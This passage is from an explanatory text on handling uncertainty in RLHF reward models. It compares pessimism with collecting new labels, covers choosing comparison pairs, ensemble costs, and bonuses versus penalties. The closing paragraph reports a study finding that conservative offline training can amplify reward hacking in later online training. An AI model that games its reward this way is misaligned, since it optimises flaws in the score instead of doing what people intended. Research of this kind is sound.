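In the four-action problem, this rule would compare a₁ or a₂ with one of the other two actions instead of comparing a₁ with a₂ again. Since a₁ and a₂ are bad, the labels would only confirm the pessimistic choice. If they were good, a pessimistic learner would keep rejecting them until the new labels revealed the mistake.

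Choosing pairs this way can save many labels. In the earlier example with politeness and invented quotations, only 10 of 1,000 comparisons involved a quotation, and the width for one quotation was 0.30. Halving that width takes 33 more comparisons if the developer chooses pairs that differ in quotations, but about 3,300 more if the developer draws pairs at random. The saving depends on knowing which features matter and on having uncertainty estimates that are high where comparisons are scarce. Eisenstein and colleagues mention that Gleave and Irving's early work on choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement gave negative results. The suspected cause they mention is that the ensemble members shared one pretrained model.

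| | Pessimism | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Extra models or samples, and missed good responses | Annotators' time and delays in training |
| Effect on thin data | Avoids the responses concerned | Improves the estimate |
| Effect on a bias all annotators share | None if the estimated uncertainty misses it | None if the same annotators label |

How practical it is to train an ensemble or collect new feedback depends on the setting. Coste and colleagues consider the compute for fine-tuning several reward models small compared with pretraining a larger one, but Pan and colleagues call the overhead of ensembles prohibitive for large models during online training. Huang and colleagues describe fresh feedback as costly and often impractical. New labels are easy to get when a program can check answers, but for medical advice every comparison may require an expert's time.

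Developers can add a bonus for uncertainty during data collection and use a penalty when training the policy they will deploy. *RewardUQ* lists methods that use such a bonus to encourage exploration. An overestimated reward is less dangerous during data collection, because the policy tries the response and annotators can correct the score. A penalty is safer for the deployed policy, since a mistake may do harm before a new label corrects it.

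*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that more conservative offline training can amplify reward hacking in later online training, when the hacking comes from responses outside the reward models' training data. The policies it examines first train conservatively on fixed data, staying close to a reference policy, and then train online against an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models.
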